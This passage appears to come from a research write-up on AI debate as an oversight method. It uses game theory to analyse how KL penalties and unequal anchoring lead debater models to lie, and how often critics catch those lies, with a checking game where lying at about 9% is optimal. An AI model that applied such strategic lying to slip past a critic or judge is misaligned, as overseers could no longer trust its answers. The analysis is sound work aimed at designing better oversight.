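The calculations so far assume that a debater knows the true answer, so every false answer is a lie. But a real debater may be mistaken, and Carro and colleagues stress that a debater lies only if it believes the claim it defends is false. Suppose a model gives one answer in ten of eleven runs and a different answer in the other. The model may be unsure of the truth, the debate may reward players who are hard to predict, or the KL penalty may have left some probability on an answer that earns less reward.

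### Answer frequencies are not beliefs

Suppose Alice is 70% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. She does best to say yes every time, which scores 0.7 on average, while always saying no scores 0.3. If she said yes only 70% of the time, to match her belief, she would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so uncertainty alone gives her no reason to vary her answer.

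A KL penalty does give her one. With a uniform reference, her odds of saying yes are exp(0.4/τ), so at τ = 0.1 she says yes 98% of the time. Her answers match her belief only if exp(0.4/τ) = 0.7/0.3, which gives τ ≈ 0.47. That temperature doesn't suit every belief, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| Alice's belief in yes | Says yes at τ = 0.1 | Says yes at τ = 0.47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
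| 55% | 73% | 55% |
| 70% | 98% | 70% |
| 90% | 99.97% | 85% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 89% |

If we know the temperature and the reference policy, we can infer a debater's belief from how often it gives each answer. At τ = 0.1, however, a debater that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" and one that is 99% sure both say "no" so rarely that it would take many thousands of samples to tell them apart.

The reference model's frequencies can be more informative. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question from many language models and grouped them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. Models that had only been pretrained and answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. For example, among questions where 70% of a model's samples agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time.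 They attribute this to pretraining, which scores a model on the probability it gives to the text that comes next. If 70% of a model's samples agreed but that answer was right only 60% of the time, the model could improve its score by shifting some probability to other answers.

Reinforcement learning scores only the answer the model gives, which removes this incentive. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models trained further on rewards or human preferences were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The odds formula also implies overconfidence. If a calibrated reference answers yes 70% of the time, training at τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of yes by e⁴, so the debater answers yes 99.2% of the time.

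A debater that reasons before it answers can vary its answer even without a KL penalty, because different runs may turn up different considerations. Each run then gives the best guess its reasoning supports. The frequencies of its answers aren't reliable probabilities either. When pretrained models reasoned step by step about grade-school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but a large share of the runs reached a different one.

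### Stating a probability

A debate can ask Alice for a probability instead of an answer. Suppose she states q and receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is yes and 1 − q² if it is no. If her belief is p, her expected score is (q − p)² below the maximum expected score. She therefore does best by always stating her actual belief, 70%. Prover-estimator debate also has one debater state probabilities, with later estimates and finally human judgment used in place of the true answer.

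A KL penalty makes the stated probabilities noisy but distorts their average much less. With a uniform reference over all values from 0 to 1, Alice states q with a probability density proportional to exp(−(q − p)²/τ), a bell curve centered on her belief p and cut off at 0 and 1. At τ = 0.1 and p = 70%, her statements average 66%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Averaging many of them therefore gives a fair estimate of her belief. If she instead answers yes or no at the same τ, she says yes 98% of the time, so the share of yes answers is far too high an estimate.

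Kovařík and Carey score numerical answers against the judge's final belief, and the second speaker has an advantage in moving that belief. Suppose the judge ends at 40% if the debater arguing for a high number speaks first, and at 70% if the debater arguing for a low number does. Kovařík and Carey prove that when a coin toss decides the order, every answer from 40% to 70% is optimal. With this scoring, a debater can answer 45% in one run and 65% in the next without lowering its expected score, even if it knows the truth.

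### The checking game

In some debates, a player who never lies earns less than one who occasionally does. Consider a game where Alice gives an answer and Bob, who can't tell whether it is true, either accepts it or pays to have it checked. The table shows Alice's payoffs, which are invented, and Bob's are the negatives of hers.

| | Bob accepts | Bob challenges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice is honest | 0 | 0.2 |
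| Alice lies | 1 | −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If Alice is always honest, Bob should stop challenging, because challenging an honest answer lowers his payoff by 0.2. If he never challenges, she should lie. If she always lies, he should always challenge, and then she should be honest again.

To find the Nash equilibrium, let Bob challenge with probability c. Honesty earns Alice 0.2c, and lying earns her (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c. She is willing to mix only if these are equal, so c = 1/2.2 = 5/11. Let Alice lie with probability ℓ. She earns ℓ if Bob accepts and 0.2(1 − ℓ) − ℓ if he challenges. He is willing to mix only if these are equal, so ℓ = 0.2/2.2 = 1/11.

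Alice therefore lies about 9% of the time, Bob challenges about 45% of the time, and the game is worth 1/11 to her. If she were always honest, Bob could hold her to zero by never challenging, so perfect honesty has an exploitability of 1/11. Nash play in this game includes some lying even without a KL penalty. The honesty margin at equilibrium is exactly zero because lies and honest answers are worth the same to Alice.

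The same steps work for other payoffs. Suppose Bob loses f when he challenges needlessly, and Alice gains g from a lie he accepts and loses d from a lie he catches. Alice then lies with probability f/(f + g + d), and Bob challenges with probability g/(f + g + d). Raising d from 1 to 9 reduces lying to 2% and challenges to 10%. If f is 0, Alice never lies, because Bob can challenge as often as he likes without losing anything.

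Game theorists call games like this one inspection games, and use them to study arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) solves a version where an inspector can check only some of a series of opportunities to cheat. Even if there is no fee for a check, using one leaves the inspector with fewer for later. A debate has this structure if Alice makes ten claims in turn and Bob can have three of them checked. Suppose she plans at most one lie, and would lose as much if he caught it as she would gain if he didn't. By von Stengel's formulas, Bob checks the first claim 26% of the time and Alice lies in it 8% of the time. Bob's best rate of checking doesn't depend on whether he missed an earlier lie, so he doesn't need to know whether he did.

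The inspector can remove most of the cheating by committing to a schedule of random checks. Von Stengel shows that the other player then obeys the rules for as long as any checks remain. In the single-answer game, suppose an ordinary program challenges exactly half of all answers. Honesty then earns Alice 0.1 and lying earns her nothing, so without a KL penalty she never lies. Bob's side loses 0.1 per game instead of 0.091. A trained Bob wouldn't keep to that rate, because challenging an opponent who never lies only loses him points. KL penalties also change both players' rates, by amounts that depend on how tightly each is tied to its reference.

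### Which debates reward unpredictability

If Bob moves last and can recognize a lie, neither player has a reason to mix. Bob challenges every lie and no honest answer, so Alice earns −1 by lying and 0 by being honest. But Bob may see the whole transcript and still not recognize a lie. In the factoring example, he reads every claim Alice makes and can't tell which is false.

Kovařík and Carey separate a debate into two phases. In the arguing phase, the debaters take turns and each sees everything that came before. Such a game always has an optimal strategy without randomness, found by working backward from the last move, as in the count-up game. In the answering phase, both debaters choose their answers at the same time. If one answer wins at least half of its debates against every other answer, a debater can give it every time.

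When debaters answer simultaneously and the possible answers beat one another in a circle, a Nash player randomizes. Suppose the truth beats lie A 60% of the time, lie A beats lie B 60% of the time, and lie B beats the truth 60% of the time. As in rock-paper-scissors, a Nash player gives each answer a third of the time. If the judge improves, so that the truth beats lie A 70% of the time, the Nash player tells the truth only 25% of the time. Lie A becomes less attractive, and because lie A is the answer that beats lie B, lie B rises to 50%.

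A player can also randomize without lying. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob picks subclaims at random, but honesty is always a best strategy for Alice. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study debates where neither side can make a false statement. In their example, a politician asks two economists, one supporting a higher minimum wage and one opposing it, to present four historical cases each. The politician knows that 32 cases support one side and 8 support the other, but not which side has the 32.

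One of their rules assigns a random winner to many pairs of arguments in advance. If the economists know which cases the other side has, they play a matrix game and may have to randomize over true arguments. Under another rule, the politician publishes a random ranking of all possible arguments, and the higher-ranked one wins. Each economist's best move is then to give the highest-ranked argument available, so neither has a reason to randomize. The side with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets of four and the other side only 70, so the ranking favors the wrong side about once in 500 debates. This predictability can reduce accuracy. As the stronger side's advantage in available arguments grows, Heckett and Conitzer's bound on errors falls much faster for the first rule, which relies on shared knowledge, than for the ranking.

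### Can language models mix?

A language model samples its output, so it might seem suited to mixed strategies. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on matching pennies with unequal prizes. One player, Row, wants to match the other, Column. Foster raised Row's prize for matching on one action, Top, from 2 times a base amount to 4 and then 8 times. At the Nash equilibrium, Row still plays Top half the time, and only Column's strategy changes.

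All six models responded to their own prize instead. When they reasoned before choosing and the prize was at its highest, they played Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time. In many replies, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly but then settled on one action. In one, Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, wrote "But since I have to pick one" after noting that it should be flipping a coin.

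Some apparent mixing came from the order in which the prompts listed the actions. With the lowest prize, where the two actions are equally good, Gemma 4 as Row chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first half the time, so Gemma 4 chose each one exactly 50% of the time overall, but an opponent who could see the prompt could have predicted every choice.

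Foster tested whether the models could at least carry out a mix chosen for them, telling them to pick one letter with a stated probability and another otherwise, with no opponent or prize. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 each picked the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal. Showing the models their previous choices made their new ones too regular. When told to mix equally, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each letter in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences.

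A tool that returns random numbers largely fixed this. The average error in the stated-probability task fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. In the game, however, the models could choose whether to use the tool, and Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions at the two higher prizes. An opponent who had studied past choices could still earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no significant gain against Haiku or Luna.

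In the checking game, a model told to challenge 5/11 of answers might therefore accept nearly all of them, because accepting is slightly more likely than challenging. Alice could then lie every time. Having a program draw the random number and apply the rule would be safer.

Foster's models had no training on these games, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a debater's probabilities directly. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can teach models to sample from stated distributions, including types of distribution absent from the training. A trained debater may mix much better than Foster's models did, but developers would have to check this before treating its varied answers as equilibrium play.

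### Telling the sources apart

You can't tell why a debater varies its answer from how often it gives each one. For example, three debaters can each give their usual answer ten times in eleven for different reasons. The first is 62% sure of that answer and has a uniform reference at τ = 0.1. The second plays the checking game at its Nash equilibrium. The third knows the truth in a two-answer debate with Δ = 0.2, a uniform reference and τ = 0.087.

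| | Unsure of the truth | Checking game | KL penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual answer is right | 62% of the time | Always | Always |
| Rarer answer earns | 0.23 less | The same | 0.2 less |
| Rarer answer with no penalty | Never | 1 time in 11 | Never |

Developers could test the debater on questions whose answers they know, comparing how often it gives an answer with how often that answer is right. If its usual answer is often wrong, uncertainty is a likely cause of the variation. This comparison can't show whether variation comes from the checking game or the penalty, and it would also flag a confidently mistaken debater as uncertain. The result may not carry over to the harder questions that debate is meant for.

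Another test is to have the debater defend each of its answers many times against the same trained opponent and compare the average scores. At a Nash equilibrium, every answer a player uses has the same average score, while a lie the debater tells only because of the KL penalty scores lower. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a similar measure, the agent score difference, which is an agent's score when arguing for the true answer minus its score when arguing for a false one. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29.

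Equal payoffs don't prove that the game rewards unpredictability, since a judge who tosses a coin would produce them too. Small differences are also hard to detect: distinguishing a 50% win rate from a 52% one with reasonable confidence takes about 5,000 debates per answer. If the debaters trained under a penalty, even a game that rewards mixing will usually show unequal payoffs, because the odds formula implies that a debater whose answers earn the same payoff copies its reference.

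Retraining at a lower temperature shows more directly whether the lying comes from the game or from the KL penalty. The lying rate falls toward zero in the two-answer debate but approaches 9% in the checking game. However, an unsure debater also settles on one answer as the temperature falls, so this test can make a guess look like knowledge. It can also mislead if the reference policy contains a rare but convincing lie, because that lie becomes more common at low temperatures.

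Another comparison is how often a debater lies when the stakes change. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) recommends comparing behavior across related games, because a flexible enough QRE can fit any behavior in a single game. Suppose the developers double the payoff of an accepted lie in the checking game, from 1 to 2. Bob then challenges 62.5% of answers, and Alice lies less often, 6.25% of the time. In the two-answer debate with τ = 0.1 and a reference that lies 30% of the time, raising the payoff of a lie by only 0.05 raises the debater's rate of lying from 5.5% to 8.7%. But a debater that lies more when lies pay more isn't necessarily responding to a penalty, since Foster's models also followed their own prizes without any debate training.

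Developers can also question the debater outside the debate, asking the same question repeatedly and in different words. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) points out that a model that generalizes perfectly would draw its answers from the same distribution for every paraphrase. It compared two versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version, which was trained on human feedback, was more sensitive to wording than the pretrained one. If a debater's answer changes between paraphrases but rarely when the same wording is repeated, the wording is a more likely cause than deliberate mixing.

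The questioning that Carro and colleagues used to select their debate topics can identify unstable opinions. But they asked each question only five times before trying paraphrases, and five repetitions are too few to reveal occasional lies. A debater that lies 5.5% of the time would give five truthful answers in a row about 75% of the time.

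## What happens when one debater is anchored more tightly than the other?

The examples so far gave both debaters the same temperature, but developers can choose a separate one for each. Debaters can also end up unequally anchored by accident. For example, a base model used as the reference for both sides might almost always tell the truth when asked a question, yet rarely object when asked to criticise someone else's answer. Unequal reward scales have a similar effect.

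Let Alice have temperature τ_A and reference x₀, and let Bob have temperature τ_B and reference y₀. Each player's best response follows from the same steps as before:

x(a) = x₀(a) exp((Ay)ₐ/τ_A) / Z_A

y(b) = y₀(b) exp(−(Aᵀx)_b/τ_B) / Z_B

Z_A and Z_B are scaling factors, as before. If both temperatures are positive, there is still only one equilibrium, because the terms that cancelled in the earlier proof don't involve the temperatures. If Alice has no penalty, her formula no longer applies and she can play any mixture of her best responses. Alice may then have several equilibrium strategies, though Bob's is still unique.

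When the players have separate temperatures, the first bound on Alice's exploitability has one term for each player's penalty. She can therefore be exploitable even if only Bob is penalized.

### Unequal precision in economics

*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) extends the logit QRE to players who differ in skill. Each player privately draws a precision, λ = 1/τ, from a distribution that everyone knows. In a heterogeneous QRE (HQRE), players respond to each other's actual average behaviour. Two debaters with fixed temperatures and uniform references are the special case where each player's distribution contains a single value. In a second version, truncated QRE, players assume that no opponent's precision exceeds a certain level, so they underestimate how well others play.

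They tested these models on 74 students, who played 17 matrix games and a zero-sum betting game. Allowing unequal precision with correct beliefs didn't significantly improve the fit in any single matrix game, and in the betting game the best-fitting HQRE had no variation in precision. The truncated version fit the betting game best. *Homogeneity Bias* cites other experiments, by McKelvey and others, that did find unequal precision in asymmetric two-by-two games.

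For debaters, the results about beliefs are more relevant than those about skill, because developers choose the temperatures. During training, a debater learns from its opponent's actual play. If the opponent improves afterwards, the debater still plays as if against the weaker opponent it trained with, much like a player in a truncated QRE.

### Unequal temperatures for cooperating models

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies HQRE to teams of language models working on a shared task. Each model has an entropy bonus whose temperature can vary by model and situation. In the version that fine-tunes the models, the temperature at each token is 0.01 or 0.1, depending on how uncertain a frozen reference model is about the next token.

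In a text version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, teams with varying temperatures scored 18.7 on average. Teams with one uniform temperature scored 17.1, and teams without an entropy bonus scored 14.3. This suggests that varying the temperature can help, but it doesn't test the effect of anchoring one player more tightly than its opponent.

Xie and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a measure of how strongly the players' choices depend on each other. In one of their examples, two players earn 1 if both go left, 0.7 if both go right and nothing otherwise. This game has three equilibria at temperatures below about 0.26 and only one above that. By their formula, the measure is zero for a two-player zero-sum matrix game, which agrees with the earlier proof.

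They also criticise debate-style coordination because the players keep randomising to protect themselves, which lowered the team's score in Hanabi. That objection doesn't apply to opposed debaters. In the checking game, Bob's randomising stops Alice from lying every time.

### The checking game with unequal penalties

In the checking game, Alice gives an answer and Bob accepts or challenges it. At the Nash equilibrium she lies 1/11 of the time and he challenges 5/11 of the time. If Bob challenges with probability c, a lie earns Alice 1 − 2.2c more than honesty. If Alice lies with probability ℓ, a challenge earns Bob 2.2ℓ − 0.2 more than accepting. The two fixed-point equations are therefore

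ln(ℓ/(1 − ℓ)) = ln(ℓ₀/(1 − ℓ₀)) + (1 − 2.2c)/τ_A

ln(c/(1 − c)) = ln(c₀/(1 − c₀)) + (2.2ℓ − 0.2)/τ_B

where ℓ₀ and c₀ are the rates in the references. Suppose Alice's reference lies 1% of the time and Bob's challenges 10% of the time. The figures below come from solving these equations, not from a cited work. The last column gives lies that Bob accepts, as a share of all answers.

| Alice's temperature | Bob's temperature | Alice lies | Bob challenges | Accepted lies |
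| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | No penalty | 9.1% | 45% | 5.0% |
| No penalty | 0.1 | 18% | 45% | 10.0% |
| No penalty | 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 30% |
| 0.1 | No penalty | 9.1% | 35% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | No penalty | 6.9% | 0% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 16% | 32% | 10.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 37% | 27% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.7% | 5.0% | 5.4% |

**Only Bob has a penalty.** One might expect Bob to challenge less, but he still challenges at the Nash rate. If he challenged less often than that, Alice would lie every time, and he would then have a strong reason to challenge. So the two settle where she is willing to mix, which is at c = 5/11 as before. But Bob's penalty pulls him toward 10%, and he only challenges 45% of the time if challenging earns him more than accepting. By his equation, it must earn 2.015τ_B more, so

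ℓ = (0.2 + 2.015τ_B)/2.2.

Alice's lying rate doubles to 18% when Bob's temperature τ_B is 0.1 and reaches 55% when it is 0.5. At about 0.99 she lies every time, and Bob challenges less than the Nash rate only above that temperature.

The increase in Alice's lying would be hard to notice in training. When Bob challenges at the Nash rate, Alice earns 1/11 on average no matter how often she lies. Both players' average scores and Bob's challenge rate therefore stay the same while her lying rate rises from 9% to 55%.

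**Only Alice has a penalty.** Bob now has no penalty and mixes only if challenging and accepting earn him the same, which requires Alice to lie exactly 1/11 of the time. Her penalty pulls her toward 1%, so lying must earn her 2.293τ_A more than honesty to keep her at that rate. It does so because Bob challenges less often:

c = (1 − 2.293τ_A)/2.2.

Alice's opponent challenges 35% of the time at τ_A = 0.1 and stops completely at about 0.44. Above that, he can't make lying more attractive by challenging less, so Alice's lying rate starts to fall, reaching 2.7% at τ_A = 1.

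Tying Alice to a nearly honest reference can therefore lead to more accepted lies. They rise from 5.0% of answers without a penalty to 9.1% at τ_A = 0.44, and fall below 5.0% only when τ_A exceeds about 0.61.

When both players have a penalty with temperature 0.1, Alice lies 16% of the time and Bob challenges 32% of the time. Compared with a penalty on Bob alone, she lies slightly less, but slightly more of her lies go unchallenged. In the last two rows of the table, where one player has a stronger penalty, Alice lies 37% of the time if that player is Bob but only 5.7% if it is Alice.

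### Why one player's penalty changes the other's behaviour

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities keep the other willing to mix. A penalty on Bob doesn't change Alice's payoffs, so he still has to challenge just as often to keep her willing to mix. But the penalty changes how often she has to lie for him to challenge at that rate.

The direction of the effect depends on Bob's reference. If his reference challenges exactly 5/11 of the time, his penalty has no effect at any temperature. At τ_B = 0.1, if it challenges 90% of the time and Alice has no penalty, she never lies and Bob challenges 55% of the time. The penalty then works like the earlier program that challenged half of all answers.

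This effect doesn't occur in the two-answer game, because Alice's lying rate doesn't depend on how Bob plays. His penalty affects only her score. If τ_A = 0.1, τ_B = 1, and both references lie 30% of the time, Bob lies 26% of the time and Alice wins about 54% of their debates.

The effect is less obvious in the earlier refutation game, where honesty is Alice's only Nash strategy but she gains by lying if Bob refutes less than 2/7 (about 29%) of the time. If only Bob has a penalty, any lies Alice tells result from it. When she never lies, refuting doesn't increase Bob's payoff, so he refutes at his reference rate. If that rate is at least 2/7, she stays honest at any temperature. At τ_B = 0.1, she lies 18% of the time if his reference rate is 10%, and 86% of the time if it is 0.1%.

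Developers could check for this problem by training a critic, with its penalty, against a prover that always tells the truth, then testing whether any lie beats honesty against that critic. If none does, honesty is an equilibrium strategy for an unpenalised prover. In the checking game with Bob's original reference and τ_B = 0.1, such a critic would challenge only 1.5% of answers, so lying would beat honesty. Lying would not beat honesty against a critic trained with the 90% reference.

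### Protocols with unequal roles

Many debate protocols give the two sides different jobs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of code review, where one debater writes a change to a program and the other looks for flaws. In the prover-estimator protocol, a penalty on the estimator mainly weakens the punishment for lying, because an honest prover with a suitable argument wins against any estimator.

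The protocol's definition of equilibrium also requires the estimator to respond nearly optimally to every strategy the prover could commit to, not only the one the prover chooses. An estimator that handles common arguments well could fail this condition if its penalty keeps it from responding properly to rare ones.

A penalty can also make it matter who commits first. In the checking game, if only Bob has a penalty, with τ_B = 0.1 and the 10% reference, Alice does best to commit to lying 14% of the time. He then challenges 25% of the time, and she earns 0.113 instead of 0.091. She lies less than the 18% in the table because she accounts for the fact that Bob would challenge more if she lied more.

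These examples favour giving the critic a weaker penalty than the prover, or a reference policy that already challenges often. But a weakly penalized critic is also freer to mislead the judge, for example by inventing quotations, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did.

### Opponents outside the penalty

A debater may later face an opponent trained further without a penalty. Suppose Alice and Bob trained with both temperatures at 0.1, and the developers then froze Bob's policy. Bob challenges 32% of the time, so a new Alice without a penalty would lie every time and earn 0.36, while the original Alice earns 0.11. If Bob had trained without a penalty against a penalised Alice, he would challenge 35% of the time, and the new Alice could still earn 0.30.

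Bob is hardest to exploit when he has trained with a penalty against an Alice who had none. At τ_B = 0.1 he challenges at the Nash rate, and no opponent can earn more than 1/11 against him. So training against an unpenalized opponent can produce a more robust critic, even though the training debates contain more lies. This depends on Alice being willing to play a mixed strategy. In the two-answer game, Bob's penalty makes him lie, and any honest opponent can exploit that.

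The Diplomacy agent described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calculates an equilibrium in which each player's temperature comes from a shared distribution, then plays at a low temperature, lower than its opponents expect. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the agent had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. As with the earlier Diplomacy results, this success may not carry over to debate.

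Changing a prompt can also change how often a model bluffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) studied a game in which each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high and decides which claims to challenge. Catching a bluff earns 4 points and a false accusation loses 2, so a challenger breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff. At the equilibrium calculated in the paper, every claim worth challenging is a bluff one time in three.

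The seven language models in the study bluffed at rates from 11% to 73%. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium or QRE tested. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 8% to at least 65% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. A critic that has learned to expect a certain rate of lying could therefore be badly prepared for the same opponent with a different prompt.

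Other researchers have measured how far models reason about their opponents. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) uses truncated QRE for this, and *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests four models on up to ten steps of such reasoning. These studies can show that one model is more strategic than another, but not how a training penalty would change either.

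None of these experiments trained opposed debaters with unequal KL penalties and counted how often each lied. Developers could do this by varying only the critic's temperature, keeping the prover's training settings fixed, and using questions with known answers. If the debate works like the two-answer game, the prover's lying rate won't change. If it works like the checking game and the critic's reference policy rarely challenges, the prover will lie more as the critic's temperature rises, even if the win rates stay the same.

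## Which Nash equilibrium remains as the penalty shrinks to zero?

If a penalty makes debaters lie, lowering both temperatures may not make them honest. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium of the debate without the penalty, but a debate can have several, and perhaps only some of them are honest. The reference policies determine which one the debaters approach.

### The closest Nash strategies

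Suppose both references give every action some probability, and both temperatures shrink to zero while their ratio stays fixed. In any zero-sum matrix game, Alice's strategy then converges to whichever of her Nash strategies has the smallest KL divergence from x₀, and Bob's converges to whichever of his has the smallest KL divergence from y₀.

The proof rests on one inequality. Let both players have temperature τ, let (x, y) be their KL-regularized equilibrium, and let (x\*, y\*) be any Nash equilibrium of the game without penalties. The saddle-point argument behind the first exploitability bound still works with y\* in place of Bob's best exploit, and it gives

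v − xᵀAy\* ≤ τ[KL(x\*‖x₀) + KL(y\*‖y₀) − KL(x‖x₀) − KL(y‖y₀)].

Since y\* holds Alice to at most v, the left-hand side can't be negative. The right-hand side can't be negative either, so

KL(x‖x₀) + KL(y‖y₀) ≤ KL(x\*‖x₀) + KL(y\*‖y₀).

So at every temperature τ, the regularized equilibrium is at least as close to the references as any Nash equilibrium. As τ falls to zero, exploitability does too, so any limit of the regularized equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. By the inequality, no other Nash equilibrium is closer to the references.

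Only one Nash equilibrium has the smallest total divergence from the players' reference strategies. Any Nash strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy for the other, so the total is smallest when each player's own divergence is smallest. If two different Nash strategies for Alice were equally close to her reference, a mixture of them would also be a Nash strategy and would be closer still, so only one can be closest.

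With unequal temperatures, the same steps give an inequality in which τ_A multiplies Alice's divergences and τ_B multiplies Bob's. As both temperatures shrink to zero, each player still converges to the Nash strategy closest to their own reference. Anchoring one debater more tightly than the other can therefore change how much they lie at a given temperature, but not the strategies they converge to.

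### The Nash strategy of greatest entropy

When the reference strategies are uniform, the KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, so the Nash strategies closest to them are those with the greatest entropy. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) selects this equilibrium in symmetric zero-sum games and proves that it is unique. Other games may have several maximum-entropy equilibria, and *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these are generally hard to compute.

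Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, gives an example with these payoffs to Alice:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Option 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The game is worth 1/3 to Alice. She can guarantee this by always choosing option 3, by choosing option 2 twice as often as option 1, or by any mixture of the two. The mixture with the greatest entropy chooses options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 21.8%, 43.6% and 34.6%.

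Leal tested which equilibria several algorithms find, including Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash. R-NaD repeatedly resets its reference to its current strategy. Starting from uniform play, it reached the mixture above. Leal also compared it with CFR+, a poker algorithm that averages its strategies over time, on 180 random games of a similar form. Both algorithms converged in 162 games. R-NaD reached the equilibrium of greatest entropy in all 162, while CFR+ ended at lower entropy in 94% of them. The proof above requires a fixed reference, and Leal states the result for R-NaD's moving reference as a conjecture.

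A different penalty can select a different equilibrium. *Convergence Analysis of Hessian-Damped Tikhonov Regularized Dynamics with Oscillation Control* (2026) proves that a vanishing penalty on squared distance from zero selects the solution with the smallest norm. In Leal's example, that solution gives option 1 a slightly lower probability, 21.4%.

### When the judge can't tell

Suppose a judge can't tell an honest argument from 999 misleading ones, so all 1,000 win equally often. Every strategy is then a Nash strategy, and the one closest to the reference is the reference itself. The debater is therefore honest 0.1% of the time if the reference is uniform, and 90% of the time if the reference is 90% honest. Being honest doesn't lower its chance of winning in either case.

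*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the earlier problem of duplicated options in games used to rank language models. It proposes an entropy measure that accounts for copies and is greatest when distinct actions are equally likely. If the 999 misleading arguments were rewordings of one lie, using this measure would raise the probability of honesty from 0.1% to 50%. It would help much less if they were 999 different lies.

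When only some lies score as well as the truth, the debater stops telling the others as the penalty shrinks to zero. Suppose the reference policy is honest 60% of the time, tells a lie the judge can't detect 10% of the time, and tells lies the judge usually rejects 30% of the time. In the limit, the debater is honest 60/70, or 86%, of the time.

If honesty is the only Nash strategy, the limit is fully honest for any reference that sometimes gives the true answer. The honest argument's probability goes to zero, whatever the reference, if no Nash strategy includes it. The checking game has only one Nash equilibrium, so Alice's probability of lying approaches 1 in 11 even if her reference almost never lies.

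Real judges will rarely produce exact ties. Suppose a lie earns just 0.001 more than the truth and the reference is 90% honest. By the odds formula, the debater lies 11% of the time at τ = 0.01, 23% at τ = 0.001 and almost always at τ = 0.0001. So an honest reference can settle a near-tie only while the temperature is well above the difference in payoff. Developers who rely on the reference to settle near-ties shouldn't lower the temperature as far as they can.

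### How quickly play reaches the limit

Getting close to the same limit can require very different temperatures. In the refutation game, honesty is Alice's only Nash strategy. In the limit, Bob refutes as often as his reference does if that is at least 2/7 of the time. Otherwise he refutes exactly 2/7 of the time, just enough to make lying no better than honesty. The next table gives Alice's lying rate when her reference lies 30% of the time, found by solving the two players' formulas numerically.

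| Bob's reference refutes | Bob refutes in the limit | Alice lies at τ = 0.1 | Alice lies at τ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 2 | 50% | 5% | 1 time in 7.6 million |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 29% | 64% | 8.7% |

Alice becomes fully honest in both cases as the temperature τ goes to zero. But when Bob's reference policy rarely refutes, his refutation rate approaches the level at which lying and honesty earn Alice the same payoff. The amount she gains by being honest therefore shrinks with τ, and her lying rate falls only in proportion to τ, to 0.9% at τ = 0.001.

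*An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (Weed, 2018) bounds how fast the solution approaches its limit in linear programs, where a single decision-maker maximizes a fixed objective. Convergence is exponentially fast as the penalty shrinks. A debater whose honesty margin stays fixed also converges exponentially fast, but the second row shows that convergence can be much slower when the opponent adapts.

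### The Consensus Game

A reference can also favor truth in a game that rewards only agreement. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used such a reference to improve a language model's answers without further training. Asking a model for the right answer to a question often gives results that conflict with showing it an answer and asking whether it is right. The game is meant to reconcile the two.

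It has two players, both based on the same model:

1. A coin toss selects the label "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees it.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list of candidates.
3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the label.
4. Both players receive 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The payoffs don't depend on which answers are true. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. The players get the highest possible payoff if the generator uses "Honolulu" to signal "correct" and "Nairobi" to signal "incorrect", and the discriminator interprets the answers that way. They do equally well if both swap the two cities. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, but only the first is truthful.

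Jacob and colleagues penalized each player's KL divergence from an initial policy taken from the language model, to favor the truthful equilibrium. The generator's initial policy favors answers to which the model assigns a higher probability when prompted for a correct answer than when prompted for an incorrect one. The discriminator's initial policy comes from the model's judgments of each answer.

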